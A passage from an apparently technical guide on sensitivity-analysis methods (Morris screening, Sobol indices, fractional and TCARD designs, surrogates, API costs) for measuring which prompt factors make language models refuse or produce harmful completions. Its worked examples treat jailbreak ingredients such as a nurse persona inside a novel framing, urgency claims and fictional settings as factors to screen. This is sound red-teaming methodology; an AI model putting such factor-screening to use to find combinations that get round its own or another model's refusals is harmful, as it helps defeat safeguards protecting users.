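A factor can also have a large local effect but a small global one. Suppose a tester has 100 harmless requests, each written once with the word "kill" and once with "stop". For a request about a frozen program, the model refuses 95% of the time with "kill" and 5% of the time with "stop". For the other 99 requests, the word makes no difference. The model refuses 50 of them 95% of the time and 49 of them 5% of the time.

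In the request about the frozen program, replacing "kill" lowers the refusal rate by 90 percentage points, so any good local method will identify the word as the cause. Across the population, however, the word's total index is only 0.01, because changing it produces a variance of about 0.20 in one request and zero in the other 99. The average is 0.002, compared with a total variance of about 0.20. The word's first-order index is 0.0001.

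The local answer is the right one for a user who wants to know why the model refused the question about the program. A developer who wants to reduce false refusals in general would gain almost nothing from retraining the model on the word "kill", and should instead find out what makes it refuse the other 50.

### Morris screening

Max Morris's screening method keeps the simplicity of changing one factor at a time but does so from many starting points. For prompts, it works like this:

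1. Pick a random level for every factor and run the prompt.
2. Change one factor to another level, run the new prompt and record the change in the outcome.
3. Leave that factor at its new level and change another one. Continue until every factor has changed once.
4. Repeat the whole path from other random starting points.

A path through k factors takes k + 1 runs and gives one effect for each factor, so r paths take r(k + 1) runs. Ten paths through four factors take 50 runs, before replicates. For a numerical input, the experimenter divides each change by the size of the step, Δ, to get what Morris called an *elementary effect*:

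elementary effect of factor i = [f(x with x_i raised by Δ) − f(x)] / Δ

The experimenter then computes the mean and standard deviation of each factor's effects. Francom and Nachtsheim (2025) explain how to interpret them in *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice*. If a factor's effects are all zero, the factor is negligible. If they are all equal but not zero, its effect is linear and doesn't depend on the other factors. If they vary, the factor either interacts with others or has a curved effect, and the method can't distinguish the two. A factor with two levels can't have a curved effect, so variation beyond chance means it interacts with other factors.

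In the two-by-two example, adding the nurse has an effect of 0 without the novel and +0.40 with it. The mean and standard deviation of these effects are both 0.20, and the nonzero standard deviation is a clear sign of an interaction. Even a single path from the neutral prompt would find the failure. It takes three runs, the same as the one-at-a-time test, but it keeps the first change in place when making the second, so it ends at the prompt with both the nurse and the novel. A single path attributes the whole effect to the factor changed last, which is why the method needs several paths.

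Positive and negative effects can cancel out in the mean. If a persona raises the refusal rate by 30 points in half of the prompts and lowers it by 30 points in the rest, its mean effect is zero. *Derivative based global sensitivity measures* (Kucherenko and Iooss, 2014) describes a revised version that averages the absolute values of the effects. This is the natural choice for factors like language, because a change from Spanish to Bengali is no more an increase than the reverse. With absolute values, even an irrelevant factor gets a score above zero, as it does with the transport index.

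The method can work well with very few runs. Francom and Nachtsheim applied it to a model with ten inputs that predicts the strength of metals. With 44 runs, it ranked input 6 as the most important, followed by inputs 3 and 7, and indicated that input 6 interacted with other inputs. A Sobol analysis with two million runs gave the same order. Input 6 explained about 70% of the variance on its own, input 3 about 10% and input 7 about 5%, and input 6 interacted with both 3 and 7. With only 1,000 runs, the Sobol results were unreliable.

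*A Mechanism and Optimization Study on the Impact of Information Density* (Jiang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) applied Morris screening and Sobol indices to language models that find names in social media posts. The factors were six properties of the training data, such as the number of duplicates. Both methods ranked the concentration of names in the text first for both models tested. However, the study trained each model on only 23 datasets, far fewer than Sobol indices for six factors normally require. Both methods probably used the same approximation fitted to those results, in which case their agreement is weak evidence.

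Kucherenko and Iooss identify two drawbacks of Morris screening. It uses large steps, so it can miss effects that appear and disappear within one step. This hardly matters for prompts, since a factor such as language has no values between Spanish and Bengali. The method also doesn't separate a factor's own effect from its interactions with other factors, which does matter for prompts. For this reason, Morris screening is usually a first step, as *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026), a paper on trust in simulations, describes. The experimenter uses it to drop unimportant factors, then runs an analysis that takes more computation on the rest.

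Screening can also miss rare failures. If only one of the 600 cells produces harmful completions, ten random paths have a 92% chance of never reaching it, and every factor would then look negligible.

### From one-step changes to the total index

With two adjustments, one-step changes give the total index exactly. Instead of always moving to a different level, the experimenter redraws the factor's level at random from its distribution, which sometimes returns the same level. And instead of taking the absolute value of the change, the experimenter squares it. If Y is the outcome for a random prompt and Y′ is the outcome after redrawing factor i, then

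T_i = E[(Y − Y′)²] / (2V(Y))

This formula, which Kucherenko and Iooss credit to Sobol' and Jansen, holds for independent factors, whether numerical or categorical. In the two-by-two example, redrawing the persona changes it half of the time, and half of those changes happen in the novel. The rate therefore changes by 0.40 in a quarter of cases and otherwise stays the same. The average squared change is 0.16 / 4 = 0.04 and the variance is 0.03, so the total index is 0.04 / (2 × 0.03) = 2/3, as before.

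A total index is an average of many local tests. The test from the neutral prompt is one of them, and it is misleading because it uses a single starting point to represent all the others.

### Averaging gradients

For numerical inputs, the step can shrink until the change per step becomes a slope. *Derivative-based global sensitivity measures* take the slope at many random points, square it and average the results:

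ν_i = E[(∂f/∂x_i)²]

Using slopes can take much less computation than computing total indices, because one backward pass gives the slopes for all inputs. Kucherenko and Iooss estimate that computing one set of slopes takes no more computation than four to six runs of the model, however many inputs there are.

The average squared slope also puts a ceiling on the total index. If the inputs are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, then

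T_i ≤ ν_i / (π²V)

The function f = x1·x2 provides a simple check:

- **Variance.** The average of f² is 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, and the average of f is 1/4. The variance V is 1/9 − 1/16 = 7/144, or about 0.0486.
- **Total index.** For a fixed x2, changing x1 gives f a variance of x2²/12, which averages 1/36. Dividing by 7/144 gives a total index of 4/7, or 0.571.
- **Bound.** The slope for x1 is x2, and its average square is 1/3. Dividing by π² × 7/144 gives 0.695.

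The bound holds and is 22% above the true value. The gradient at (0,0) is zero for both inputs, but the average over many points shows that both inputs matter.

The margin is 22% when the output is a straight-line function of the input, but otherwise it can be far larger. In one of Kucherenko and Iooss's test functions, an input with a total index of 0.79 has a bound of 3.83. For input 6 of the metal-strength model, Francom and Nachtsheim got a bound of 1.6, which is uninformative because a total index can't exceed 1. A large bound is therefore not evidence that an input matters. A small bound is still a good reason to drop an input. For inputs 4 and 8, the bounds after 200 runs were close to zero, which correctly showed that neither input mattered.

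The bounds can reverse the ranking given by the total indices, because a function can have steep slopes while its value changes little. For example, in f = x1 + 0.1·sin(20πx2), x2 adds a small but rapid ripple. The total indices are 0.94 for x1 and 0.06 for x2, but the bounds are 1.1 and 22.6.

For categorical factors, the bound fails altogether. The theorem requires a function with a slope everywhere and inputs that vary continuously, and there is no slope between English and Swahili. Kucherenko and Iooss give a more general version in which a constant that depends on the input's distribution replaces 1/π²:

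C = 4 × [largest value of min(F, 1 − F) / density]²

F is the share of the distribution that lies below a given point. Suppose an input is near 0 half of the time, near 1 the other half, and almost never in between. In the gap, F is 1/2 and the density is almost zero, so C is very large. As the two clusters shrink towards two separate categories, C grows without limit and the bound becomes useless. The function could be flat around both 0 and 1 and jump in the gap. Every measured slope would then be zero, even though the input fully determined the output.

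An experimenter could average squared gradients along the line between the embeddings of two prompts, much as integrated gradients averages unsquared gradients, but most points on that line don't correspond to a real prompt. Redrawing factor levels is simpler and gives the total index itself rather than a bound on it.

### A gradient bound and an analysis of variance on the same models

*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, whose analysis of variance compared prompt templates with questions, also calculated a gradient bound for the same 11 models. The models came from four series, and the largest had 4 billion parameters. The study combined 12 templates with 500 questions from each of four multiple-choice tests. The output for the bound was the log-probability of the correct answer's letter.

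The bound comes from a *first-order Taylor expansion*, which approximates a function near a point by a straight line. Let h be the list of numbers that represents a prompt at some layer of the model, and let Δh be the difference between the lists for two versions of the prompt. Then

change in log-probability ≈ sum of (each slope × the matching number in Δh)

and the absolute value of this sum can't be larger than the size of the gradient times the size of Δh. If the product is small, the two versions should give nearly the same output.

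The researchers compared this product, averaged over layers, with PromptSensiScore, an existing measure of how much a model's results depend on the template. For each question, PromptSensiScore is the fraction of template pairs in which one template leads to a right answer and the other to a wrong one. If a model answers a question correctly with a share p of the 12 templates, the score is (24/11) × p(1 − p), which is proportional to the variance across templates for that question. Averaging that variance over questions gives the numerator of the template's total index, so the study compared a local measure with a global one.

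Within each series, models with a higher bound also had a higher PromptSensiScore. The paper calls the correlation strong but gives no coefficient, and each series contains only two or three models. This is therefore weak evidence that gradients can substitute for a global analysis.

In the study, using the bound to decide which output was more sensitive would also have given the wrong answer in one comparison. The researchers repeated the calculation for the probability that the model would reply with a random digit instead of an answer letter. The bound was higher for digits than for letters, but the actual changes in log-probability were much smaller for digits.

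In the analysis of variance, templates affected the logits more than questions did for most of the models. The bound could not have shown this, because it compares templates for the same question and does not measure how much the questions differ. The result also applies only to logits, not to the models' answers. Some of the 12 templates end with "Answer:", which prompts the model to give a letter, and others stop after the last option. A template can raise the logits of all the letters together without changing which one the model prefers.

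A first-order approximation is reliable only for small changes, because the terms it leaves out grow with the square of the distance. In Llama 3.2-3B, the size of Δh rose from almost zero in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones. Once the omitted terms matter, the product is no longer an upper bound. For example, the gradient of f = x1·x2 is zero at (0,0), so the supposed bound is zero for a move of any size. Yet moving to (1,1) raises the output by 1. A persona or a translation changes a prompt much more than a new template does, so the approximation is likely to be worse for most prompt factors.

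The researchers also tested whether Δh causes the difference in output. While a model processed one version of a prompt, they replaced its internal state at one layer with the state from the other version. In Qwen1.5-4B, the average difference in log-probability fell from 2.49 to 1.66 when they did this a quarter of the way through the network, and to 0.73 three quarters of the way through. Copying more of one computation into another makes the outputs more alike in almost any network, so this does not show that the bound is accurate.

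*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) takes another approach between local and global analysis. It splits a model's output score into interactions and tracks how these change with the prompt in 50 open models. Larger models within a series were less sensitive. The results also suggest that a single worked example in the prompt makes a model largely insensitive to differences between templates. If so, the template's importance depends on whether the prompt contains an example, and testing only prompts without examples would overstate that importance for prompts that have them.

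### Sobol indices inside a model

*Beyond Importance* (Guo, Du and Chen, 2026) applied the formula for the total index to the components of a language model instead of its inputs. GPT-2 small has 24 components, because each of its 12 layers has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP, which processes each token separately. The main task was to complete factual statements such as "Yahoo! Tech is owned by", and the outcome was the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a wrong one.

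For each of 500 prompts, they replaced one component's output with its output for another prompt and measured the change in the outcome. They averaged the squared changes and divided by twice the outcome's variance to get a *swap index*. They also set the component's output to zero, which gave a *zero index* on the same scale.

The MLP in the first layer had the highest swap index of all 24 components, but three standard importance scores ranked it 9th (deletion), 11th (direct contribution to the answer) and 13th (a gradient-based method). Its swap index was 2.3 times its zero index, so giving the model the wrong information did more damage than giving it none. In the Yahoo example, inserting the MLP's output for "Cologne Carnival can be found in" moved the correct answer from 1st place to 95th.

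The swap index was 0.214 when the two prompts differed in both subject and relation (such as "is owned by"). It was 0.172 when they shared only the subject and 0.081 when they shared only the relation, so the component mainly carries the relation. The same approach should work for refusals. A tester could swap component outputs between prompts that differ only in persona, then only in framing, to find where in the model each factor has its effect.

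A pruning test supports the new ranking. When the researchers kept only the two components with the highest swap indices and set the other 22 to zero, GPT-2 small still got 70.0% of the answers right. Keeping the top two from the deletion ranking gave 57.4%.

The ranking changes between tasks. When the task was to identify which of two people a sentence referred to, attention in the late layers of GPT-2 small mattered most, and two of the standard scores agreed on this. Deleting the first MLP now did more damage than swapping it.

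These are not true Sobol indices, because a model's components depend on one another. Each replacement also came from one of the ten most similar prompts rather than a random one, to avoid putting the model in an unnatural state. A true total index cannot exceed 1, so Guo and colleagues treat any higher value as a sign that the model entered such a state anyway. They tested only two small models, on tasks with one-token answers.

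The importance scores disagree with the swap index largely because removing something and replacing it test different things, as they also do in prompts. Deleting "I am a nurse" tests whether stating a persona matters, while replacing it with "I am a police officer" tests whether the choice of persona matters. If a model refuses every user who mentions a job, deleting the statement will have a large effect and replacing it will have none.

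### Choosing a method

The choice depends mainly on the question and on how much access the experimenter has to the model.

| Question | Method | Access needed | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why did the model refuse this prompt? | Delete or replace words, singly and in pairs | Responses | Do the same with random words |
| Which of the thousands of tokens in this prompt are worth testing? | Gradients or integrated gradients | Model internals | Delete the top-scoring tokens |
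| Which of many factors can I ignore? | Morris screening | Responses | Change the ignored factors together in some new random prompts |
| Which factors account for the variation across a population? | First-order and total indices | Responses | Examine the prompts where each factor changes the outcome most |
| Where in the model does a factor have its effect? | Swap outputs between prompts that differ only in that factor | Model internals | Repeat with prompts that differ in another factor |

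Someone testing a commercial model through its public interface can use every method in the table that needs only the model's responses, so lack of access to the model's internals is rarely a reason to avoid a global analysis. The number of queries required is a more common obstacle.

A tester can check whether a local result holds globally by treating the suspected cause as a factor. If deleting "nurse" changes a harmful completion into a refusal, the tester can draw 50 random prompts from the population and run each one twice, once with "I am a nurse" and once with "I live in a medium-sized town". If the outcome differs between the two versions for most prompts, the persona has a general effect. If it differs only for prompts set in a novel, the persona interacts with the fictional setting.

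An analyst can check a global result locally by starting with the prompts where the factor had its largest effect. If persona has a high total index, the analyst can take the pairs of prompts that differ only in persona and have the most different outcomes, then replace individual words in the persona sentence. If the effect disappears when "teacher" replaces "nurse", the occupation is responsible. If the effect remains even when the sentence about the medium-sized town replaces the persona sentence, it comes from having an extra sentence, and the factor needs a new name.

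When the two kinds of result disagree, these steps will usually show why:

1. Take new replicates of the prompts in the local test, in case the difference was due to chance.
2. If the local result came from gradients or another attribution method, change the words and count refusals. If the count contradicts the attribution, discard the attribution.
3. Repeat the local test from several other cells. If the effect appears in some and not in others, the factor interacts with something that differs between them.
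4. If the effect is real but the index is small, look up how much weight the population gives to the prompts where it occurs. A failure that affects 1 prompt in 1,000 will barely change any index, and may still be the one that most needs fixing.

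## Choosing which prompts to run, and what it costs

The earlier specification has 600 cells and 100 base requests, which makes 60,000 prompts. Running every prompt five times takes 300,000 completions (generated responses). This full grid gives a rate for every cell, so the experimenter can compute any index and later reweight the results for another population. The one-at-a-time test takes only 17 × 100 × 5 = 8,500 completions, but it never combines two changes.

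The full grid is large mainly because it runs each cell 500 times, far more than the indices require. The experimenter could instead draw 12 base requests afresh for each cell and take one response to each, for a total of 7,200 completions. If the true rate in a cell is 12%, an estimate from 12 responses has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, so a single cell's estimate is nearly useless. But each language appears in 120 cells and 1,440 responses, so its average has a standard error of about 0.9 points. Chance errors also make the cells look more different than they are. The experimenter can correct for this by subtracting one twelfth of the variance within cells from the variance between them.

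For four factors this is probably the best design, because every combination gets some responses. It becomes impossible as the number of factors grows. Ten factors with five levels each make almost ten million combinations, so the experimenter has to leave most of them out.

### Random prompts and regression

The simplest way to leave cells out is to draw each prompt's base request and its level of each factor at random, much as Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues drew their combinations of persona and wording. To estimate a factor's first-order index, the experimenter groups the responses by level and compares the averages. Every response is used in the estimate for every factor, so adding a factor doesn't require more responses.

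Estimators like this are called "given-data" estimators because they work on any existing sample of inputs and outputs. *Scalable extensions to given-data Sobol' index estimators* (Portone, Debusschere and colleagues, 2025) adapts them to models with more than 10,000 inputs. When an input is numerical, the experimenter has to divide its range into groups. The paper shows that the usual choice, groups of equal probability, can bias the index even in large samples. Most prompt factors already have discrete levels, so this problem mainly affects numerical factors such as context length.

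Base requests have a different problem, because there are many of them and each gets few responses. Zhang and Chen (2026) show in *Nested Simulation Methods for Sobol' Index Estimation* that if each level of a factor has n responses, the factor's uncorrected index is too high by (1 − S)/n on average, where S is the true index. With five responses per request, the index for base requests would be about 0.20 even if the choice of request had no effect.

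Zhang and Chen also show how to split a fixed budget between sampling more levels and running each one more often. If the requests' average outcomes are normally distributed, their formula divides 7,000 responses into about 208 requests with 34 responses each when the true index is 0.3, and about 51 requests with 136 responses each when it is 0.05. Because the index isn't known in advance, they estimate it in a pilot that uses about a tenth of the budget. An experimenter who subtracts the bias can use more requests with fewer responses each.

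Estimating interactions from random prompts requires a regression. In the 600-cell specification, a regression with all separate effects and all pairwise interactions has 112 coefficients: 1 for the overall mean, 16 for separate effects and 95 for pairs. The three-way and four-way interactions would add another 488. Leaving those out makes the regression manageable, but the total indices are correct only if the omitted interactions are small.

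Shyamal, Zhang and Uhler (2025), in *Probabilistic Factorial Experimental Design for Combinatorial Interventions*, studied experiments in which each of several treatments is randomly present or absent. They prove that including each treatment with probability one half is very close to optimal, whether the regression includes only pairwise interactions or larger ones too. Their proof assumes that chance variation is the same for every combination. That isn't true of harmful completions, because a rate of 2% varies less than a rate of 42%. The result still supports the earlier advice to run the levels equally often and apply other weights afterwards.

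### Sobol sampling with two matrices

The standard way to estimate total indices makes no assumption about which interactions exist. Puy, Lo Piano and colleagues (2021), in *sensobol*, a software package for computing Sobol indices, describe it for numerical inputs. For prompts, it works like this:

1. Draw N random prompts and write them as the rows of a table, with one column for each factor. Call this table A.
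2. Draw another N prompts in the same way and call this table B.
3. For each factor i, copy A and replace column i with the same column from B. Call the result A_i.
4. Run every prompt in A, in B and in each A_i.

With k factors there are k + 2 tables, so the scheme takes N(k + 2) runs. If base request is the fifth factor and N is 1,000, that is 7,000 completions.

A prompt in A differs from the same row of A_i only in factor i, so comparing the two shows the effect of changing that factor alone. A prompt in B shares only factor i with the same row of A_i, so comparing those two shows how far the factor predicts the outcome by itself. The estimators are:

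T_i = average of [f(A) − f(A_i)]² / 2V

S_i = average of f(B) × [f(A_i) − f(A)] / V

Here f is the outcome of a row and V is the variance of the outcome. The first formula is Jansen's, which *A comprehensive comparison of total-order estimators for global sensitivity analysis* (2020) describes as current best practice. It applies the earlier formula for redrawing a factor's level to a sample.

Here are four rows for the earlier two-by-two example:

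| Row | A | B | A with persona from B | A with framing from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No persona, plain: 0.02 | No persona, plain: 0.02 | No persona, plain: 0.02 | No persona, plain: 0.02 |
| 2 | No persona, novel: 0.02 | Nurse, plain: 0.02 | Nurse, novel: 0.42 | No persona, plain: 0.02 |
| 3 | Nurse, plain: 0.02 | No persona, novel: 0.02 | No persona, plain: 0.02 | Nurse, novel: 0.42 |
| 4 | Nurse, novel: 0.42 | Nurse, novel: 0.42 | Nurse, novel: 0.42 | Nurse, novel: 0.42 |

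Taking the persona from B changes the rate only in row 2, by 0.40. The average squared change is 0.16 / 4 = 0.04 and V is 0.03, so T = 0.04 / (2 × 0.03) = 2/3, which is the true value. For the first-order index, row 2 contributes 0.02 × 0.40 = 0.008 and the other rows contribute 0. The average is 0.002, so S = 0.002 / 0.03 = 0.07, but the true value is 1/3. Four rows are far too few for either estimator, and the estimate of T is correct here only by chance.

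First-order estimates usually need more rows than total-index estimates. Puy and colleagues ran the scheme on a test function with eight inputs and N = 1,024, which took 10,240 runs. For the most important input, the 95% confidence interval was 0.58 to 0.85 for the first-order index and 0.73 to 0.87 for the total index. That function has no randomness, so intervals for a language model would probably be wider.

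They also computed the indices of a dummy input that has no effect. The third-ranked input had a total index of 0.035, but the dummy's was higher, so the sample was too small to show that the third-ranked input mattered.

With a language model, a dummy factor can get a very high total index. If each prompt gets one response, scored as harmful or not, Jansen's formula counts chance differences between responses as an effect. In the two-by-two example, the dummy's total index would be about 0.72. To correct this, the experimenter can run table A a second time, which takes another N completions. Half the average squared difference between the two runs estimates the chance variance. The experimenter then subtracts this estimate from V and from half the average squared change for each factor. The first-order formula doesn't have this bias, because it multiplies separate responses whose chance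 errors are independent.

The first-order formula is a type of estimator that can perform very poorly when the average outcome is high, according to *Monte Carlo estimators of first-and total-orders Sobol' indices* (2020). Suppose a model refuses 98% of prompts entirely at random. With N = 1,000, the standard error of each first-order index is about 0.32 if refusals are scored as 1 and other responses as 0, but about 0.045 if the scores are swapped, although the true indices are the same. Subtracting the mean from every outcome reduces the error equally well. For indices below about 0.1, Zhang and Chen recommend an estimator by Art Owen that multiplies two differences but needs more runs per row.

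Pairwise indices require a second set of mixed tables, each a copy of B with one column from A. For example, the copy of A with B's persona column and the copy of B with A's language column share only their persona and language columns, so comparing them shows how well that pair predicts the outcome. The second set raises the total to N(2k + 2), or 12,000 completions, which covers all ten pairs.

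### Fractional designs

A *fractional design* runs a carefully chosen part of the grid. Suppose each of the four prompt factors has two levels: no persona or a nurse, a plain request or a novel, English or Swahili, and short or long. The full grid has 16 cells. This design uses eight of them, making the context long when an odd number of the other three factors are at their second level:

| Run | Persona | Framing | Language | Length | Harmful rate |
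|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Plain | English | Short | 0.10 |
| 2 | None | Plain | Swahili | Long | 0.10 |
| 3 | None | Novel | English | Long | 0.10 |
| 4 | None | Novel | Swahili | Short | 0.10 |
| 5 | Nurse | Plain | English | Long | 0.10 |
| 6 | Nurse | Plain | Swahili | Short | 0.10 |
| 7 | Nurse | Novel | English | Short | 0.30 |
| 8 | Nurse | Novel | Swahili | Long | 0.30 |

Each level appears in four runs, and each pair of levels from different factors appears in two. Comparing the four nurse runs with the other four therefore gives the persona's separate effect without mixing in the other factors' separate effects.

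The interactions are harder to separate. In runs 1, 2, 7 and 8, persona and framing are either both at their first level or both at their second, and language and length match in exactly the same runs. Any estimate of the persona-framing interaction is therefore the sum of that interaction and the language-length interaction. Statisticians call this *aliasing*.

Two explanations fit the rates in the table equally well. The more obvious one is that a nurse and a novel together raise the rate to 0.30. The other is that persona and framing have only separate effects, and language and length interact. The two explanations differ in the eight cells that the design left out. For a plain request in English with a long context and no persona, the first predicts a rate of 0.10 and the second predicts 0. For a nurse asking for a novel in English with a long context, they predict 0.30 and 0.20. Running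 those two cells would distinguish between the explanations.

Any choice of eight cells would have this problem, because eight averages can't determine 11 unknowns: the overall mean, four separate effects and six pairwise interactions. In the 600-cell specification, separating all the pairwise effects would take at least 112 cells.

Aliasing is acceptable when the experimenter wants a rough ranking of separate effects, has good reason to think that one of two aliased interactions is negligible, or plans to run more cells after finding something, but not when the purpose is to find dangerous combinations. The separate effects in this design are also aliased with three-way interactions, so a failure that needs three factors at once could look like the effect of the fourth. Morris screening uses random starting points, so it has no fixed pattern of this kind.

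### Two recent designs for prompts

Yu, Zhao and Zhu (2026), in *Design-Driven Inference for Online Experiments*, tested four two-level prompt factors by asking DeepSeek's deepseek-v4pro model to prove a standard result in statistics. The factors were whether a statement of the model's role came before or after the problem, whether the prompt included formulas, whether it was long or short, and whether the role description was precise or vague. They ran all 16 combinations once in each of eight batches, for 128 responses. The outcome was a score out of 6 for the proof, minus one point per 1,000 tokens.

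The experiment was designed to end early if the first two factors had little effect. Checking an ordinary significance test after every batch would cause too many false conclusions, so the researchers used *e-values*, a measure of evidence that remains valid however often they check it. With this procedure, they stopped after four batches and concluded that the combined effect of role position and formulas was below the threshold of 0.5. Three competing procedures were still inconclusive after all eight batches.

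The researchers seem to go too far in calling the benefit of these factors modest and probably not worth much effort. They coded the two levels as −1 and +1, so their estimate of 0.283 for formulas means a difference of 0.57 points between prompts with and without formulas. The experiment also used a single problem, so it can't show whether formulas help with other problems.

For larger experiments, Yu and colleagues recommend *orthogonal arrays*, a family of balanced designs that includes the eight-run table above. With seven two-level factors, an array needs 16 runs instead of 128. They acknowledge that this keeps interactions from distorting the estimates of the separate effects but doesn't identify the interactions themselves.

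Orthogonal arrays put about half of the optional components into every prompt, which may be too many, because a prompt with seven or eight added instructions can confuse a model. *TCARD* (Xie, Lekivetz and Deng, 2026) therefore introduces designs in which every prompt has the same small number of components. A computer search chooses the prompts so that all components appear about equally often, as do all pairs of components.

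They tested 15 instructions for solving school mathematics problems, such as "Think through this step by step", on Llama 3.1 8B. Each prompt contained exactly three instructions, which gives 455 possible combinations. Each design ran 21 of these on 200 problems each, for a total of 4,200 completions. A one-at-a-time pilot with another 800 completions gave rough effect sizes for tuning the search.

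The tuned designs estimated the effects of all 15 instructions with similar precision. In a random selection of 21 combinations, the standard error of the least precise estimate was almost three times that of the most precise. In all three tuned designs, telling the model to set up equations or draw a table reduced its accuracy.

Xie and colleagues then used each design's results to build one prompt from the three instructions that seemed most helpful and another from the three that seemed most harmful, and tested both on new problems. The harmful prompt reduced accuracy by 4 to 7 percentage points for eight of the nine designs, all but the tuned design that had fitted its own data best. Helpful instructions were harder to find. The best gains were 1.8 points from one tuned design and 1.1 points each from another tuned design and the random selection, with standard errors of 1.3 to 1.6 points.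 The experiment therefore shows that balance makes precision more even, but not that it leads to better prompts.

A safety tester could use the same approach to screen 15 attack components, such as a claim of urgency or a fictional setting. With 21 prompts, each pair of components appears together in only 0.6 prompts on average, so the design is suitable only for finding components that have an effect on their own.

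### Surrogate models

A *surrogate* is an approximation of the model's behaviour that takes little compute to run. The experimenter fits it to the cells that were run, uses it to predict the others, and computes the indices from the predictions. Engineers do this routinely. For example, Francom and Nachtsheim computed their indices for the metal-strength model from a surrogate fitted to 1,000 runs.

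The indices then describe the surrogate, which may differ from the model. In the two-by-two example, a regression without an interaction term would give persona and framing first-order and total indices of one half each. For both factors, the true first-order index is one third and the true total index is two thirds. Someone who saw only the surrogate's indices would conclude that the factors don't interact.

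Panin (2019), in *Risk of estimators for Sobol' sensitivity indices based on metamodels*, proved a limit on how wrong the indices can be:

error of any index ≤ typical error of the surrogate / standard deviation of the outcome

The typical error is the root mean square of the differences between the surrogate and the model. A surrogate that explains 99% of the variance has a ratio of 0.1, so every index is within 0.1 of the truth. One that explains 90% has a ratio of 0.32, so its indices are only guaranteed to be within 0.32. Actual errors are often smaller than this limit. For example, the regression without an interaction has a ratio of 0.58, but its indices are off by only 0.17.

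The experimenter can estimate the ratio by running new prompts from the same population and comparing the results with the surrogate's predictions. For a language model, each comparison needs the average of several responses to the same prompt, because the surrogate can't predict chance variation and would otherwise look worse than it is.

Surrogates work less well for prompts than for simulators. Panin finds that they improve fastest when the function is smooth and noise-free and has few inputs. A surrogate can estimate results between tested points when the function is smooth, but results in English and Spanish don't determine the result in Swahili.

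A surrogate can also miss a rare failure and pass the check. Suppose only one of the 600 cells produces harmful completions, and the experimenter fits the surrogate to 300 cells and checks it on another 60. The dangerous cell has a 40% chance of being in neither group. In that case, the surrogate would predict a rate of zero everywhere, and the check would find no errors.

### Tokens and money

Providers charge separately for the tokens a model reads and those it writes. On 23 November 2026, OpenAI's *Flagship models* page listed GPT-6.1 Sol at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Suppose that a prompt without padding has 100 tokens and a response has 300. The full grid then costs about $17,600:

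| Padding | Cost per completion | Cost of 75,000 completions |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0.0032 | $240 |
| 1,000 tokens | $0.0052 | $390 |
| 10,000 tokens | $0.0232 | $1,740 |
| 100,000 tokens | $0.2032 | $15,240 |

The longest level of one factor accounts for 87% of the total cost. By the rule of thumb in Anthropic's *Pricing*, 100,000 tokens are about 75,000 English words.

At the same prices, the designs compare as follows. For the eight-run fraction, "long" means 10,000 tokens, and each cell gets 500 completions.

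| Design | Completions | Cost | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full grid | 300,000 | $17,600 | Cost |
| Every cell, 12 requests each | 7,200 | $420 | Imprecise rates for single cells |
| Random prompts with regression | 7,000 | $410 | Assumes larger interactions are small |
| Sobol sampling, N = 1,000 | 7,000 | $410 | No pairwise indices |
| Sobol sampling with pairwise indices | 12,000 | $700 | Imprecise small indices |
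| One at a time | 8,500 | $140 | No interactions |
| Eight-run fraction | 4,000 | $50 | Two levels per factor, aliased interactions |

The one-at-a-time test uses more completions than Sobol sampling but costs a third as much, because only one of its 17 cells has 100,000 tokens of padding.

A more capable model costs more. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, at which the full grid would cost about $70,000. If a model wrote 3,000 tokens of reasoning before each answer and the provider charged for them as output, the reasoning would add $9,000 to the cost of the grid at GPT-6.1 Sol's prices. The judge adds less because it doesn't need to read the padding. If it read 500 tokens and wrote 10 for each response, judging the full grid with GPT-6.1 Sol would cost $330.

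The best way to save money on long contexts is *caching*, in which the provider stores the processed beginning of a prompt and charges less when another prompt begins the same way. OpenAI's price for cached input to GPT-6.1 Sol was $0.10 per million tokens, a twentieth of the normal price. The specification suits caching because the padding always comes first and there are only five padding texts in each language. If the experimenter sends all the prompts with the same padding together, nearly every one can use the stored text, and the full grid costs about $1,800. Anthropic also takes 50% off requests that can wait for batch processing, and this discount can be combined with caching.

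Where caching isn't available, the experimenter can run fewer of the longest prompts and give their responses more weight in the analysis. A standard rule in survey sampling is to sample each group in inverse proportion to the square root of its cost per prompt. That would give 100,000-token prompts about 5.5% of the runs instead of 25%. For 7,000 random prompts, the total cost would fall from $410 to about $130, but the standard error of the rate of harmful responses at that length would slightly more than double.

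## Noise, judge errors and rare outcomes

A ranking of factors can be wrong even when the design is sound. Random variation between responses can make an irrelevant factor look important, and so can a judge that makes more mistakes at one level of a factor than at another. If harmful completions are very rare, there may be too few to rank the factors.

### Which variance to report

In the two-by-two example, a single yes-or-no outcome has a variance of 0.1056. Differences between the cells explain 0.03 of this, or 28%, and the other 72% is chance. Even in the riskiest cell, where 42 out of 100 responses are harmful, the prompt doesn't determine which ones.

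Earlier, dividing by the variance of single outcomes instead of the variance of the rates lowered the persona's first-order index from 0.33 to 0.09, but this doesn't change the order of the factors. A report should normally use the variance of the rates, because that is the part the prompt can change, and also give the 28%. A reader who saw only the 0.09 might conclude that prompts hardly matter, although one combination makes harm 21 times as likely.

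Using rates averages over the random responses first, which discards information about their spread. Hart, Alexanderian and Gremaud (2016), in *Efficient Computation of Sobol' Indices for Stochastic Models*, give the example Y = μ + σW, where μ and σ are inputs and W is noise with a mean of zero. Averaging over the noise leaves only μ, so σ gets an index of zero. They instead hold the noise fixed, compute the indices as if the model were deterministic, and average those indices over many draws of the noise. If μ ranges from 0 to 1 and σ from 1 to 2, σ has an average index of 0.34.

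For prompts, this matters only with graded harm scores, as in the earlier example where a persona changed the spread of the scores but not their mean. Holding the noise fixed has no clear meaning for a language model, because the same random numbers can produce unrelated responses to two different prompts. It is simpler to analyse a second outcome, such as the share of responses that score above 0.8.

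### Too few replicates

Suppose the experimenter adds language to the two-by-two example as a third factor with two levels, and language has no effect at all. There are now eight cells. Chance differences between the English and Swahili versions of a cell will make language seem to matter. This table shows roughly what the experimenter would measure on average:

| Replicates per cell | Total index of language (true value 0) | Total index of persona (true value 0.67) |
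|---|---|---|
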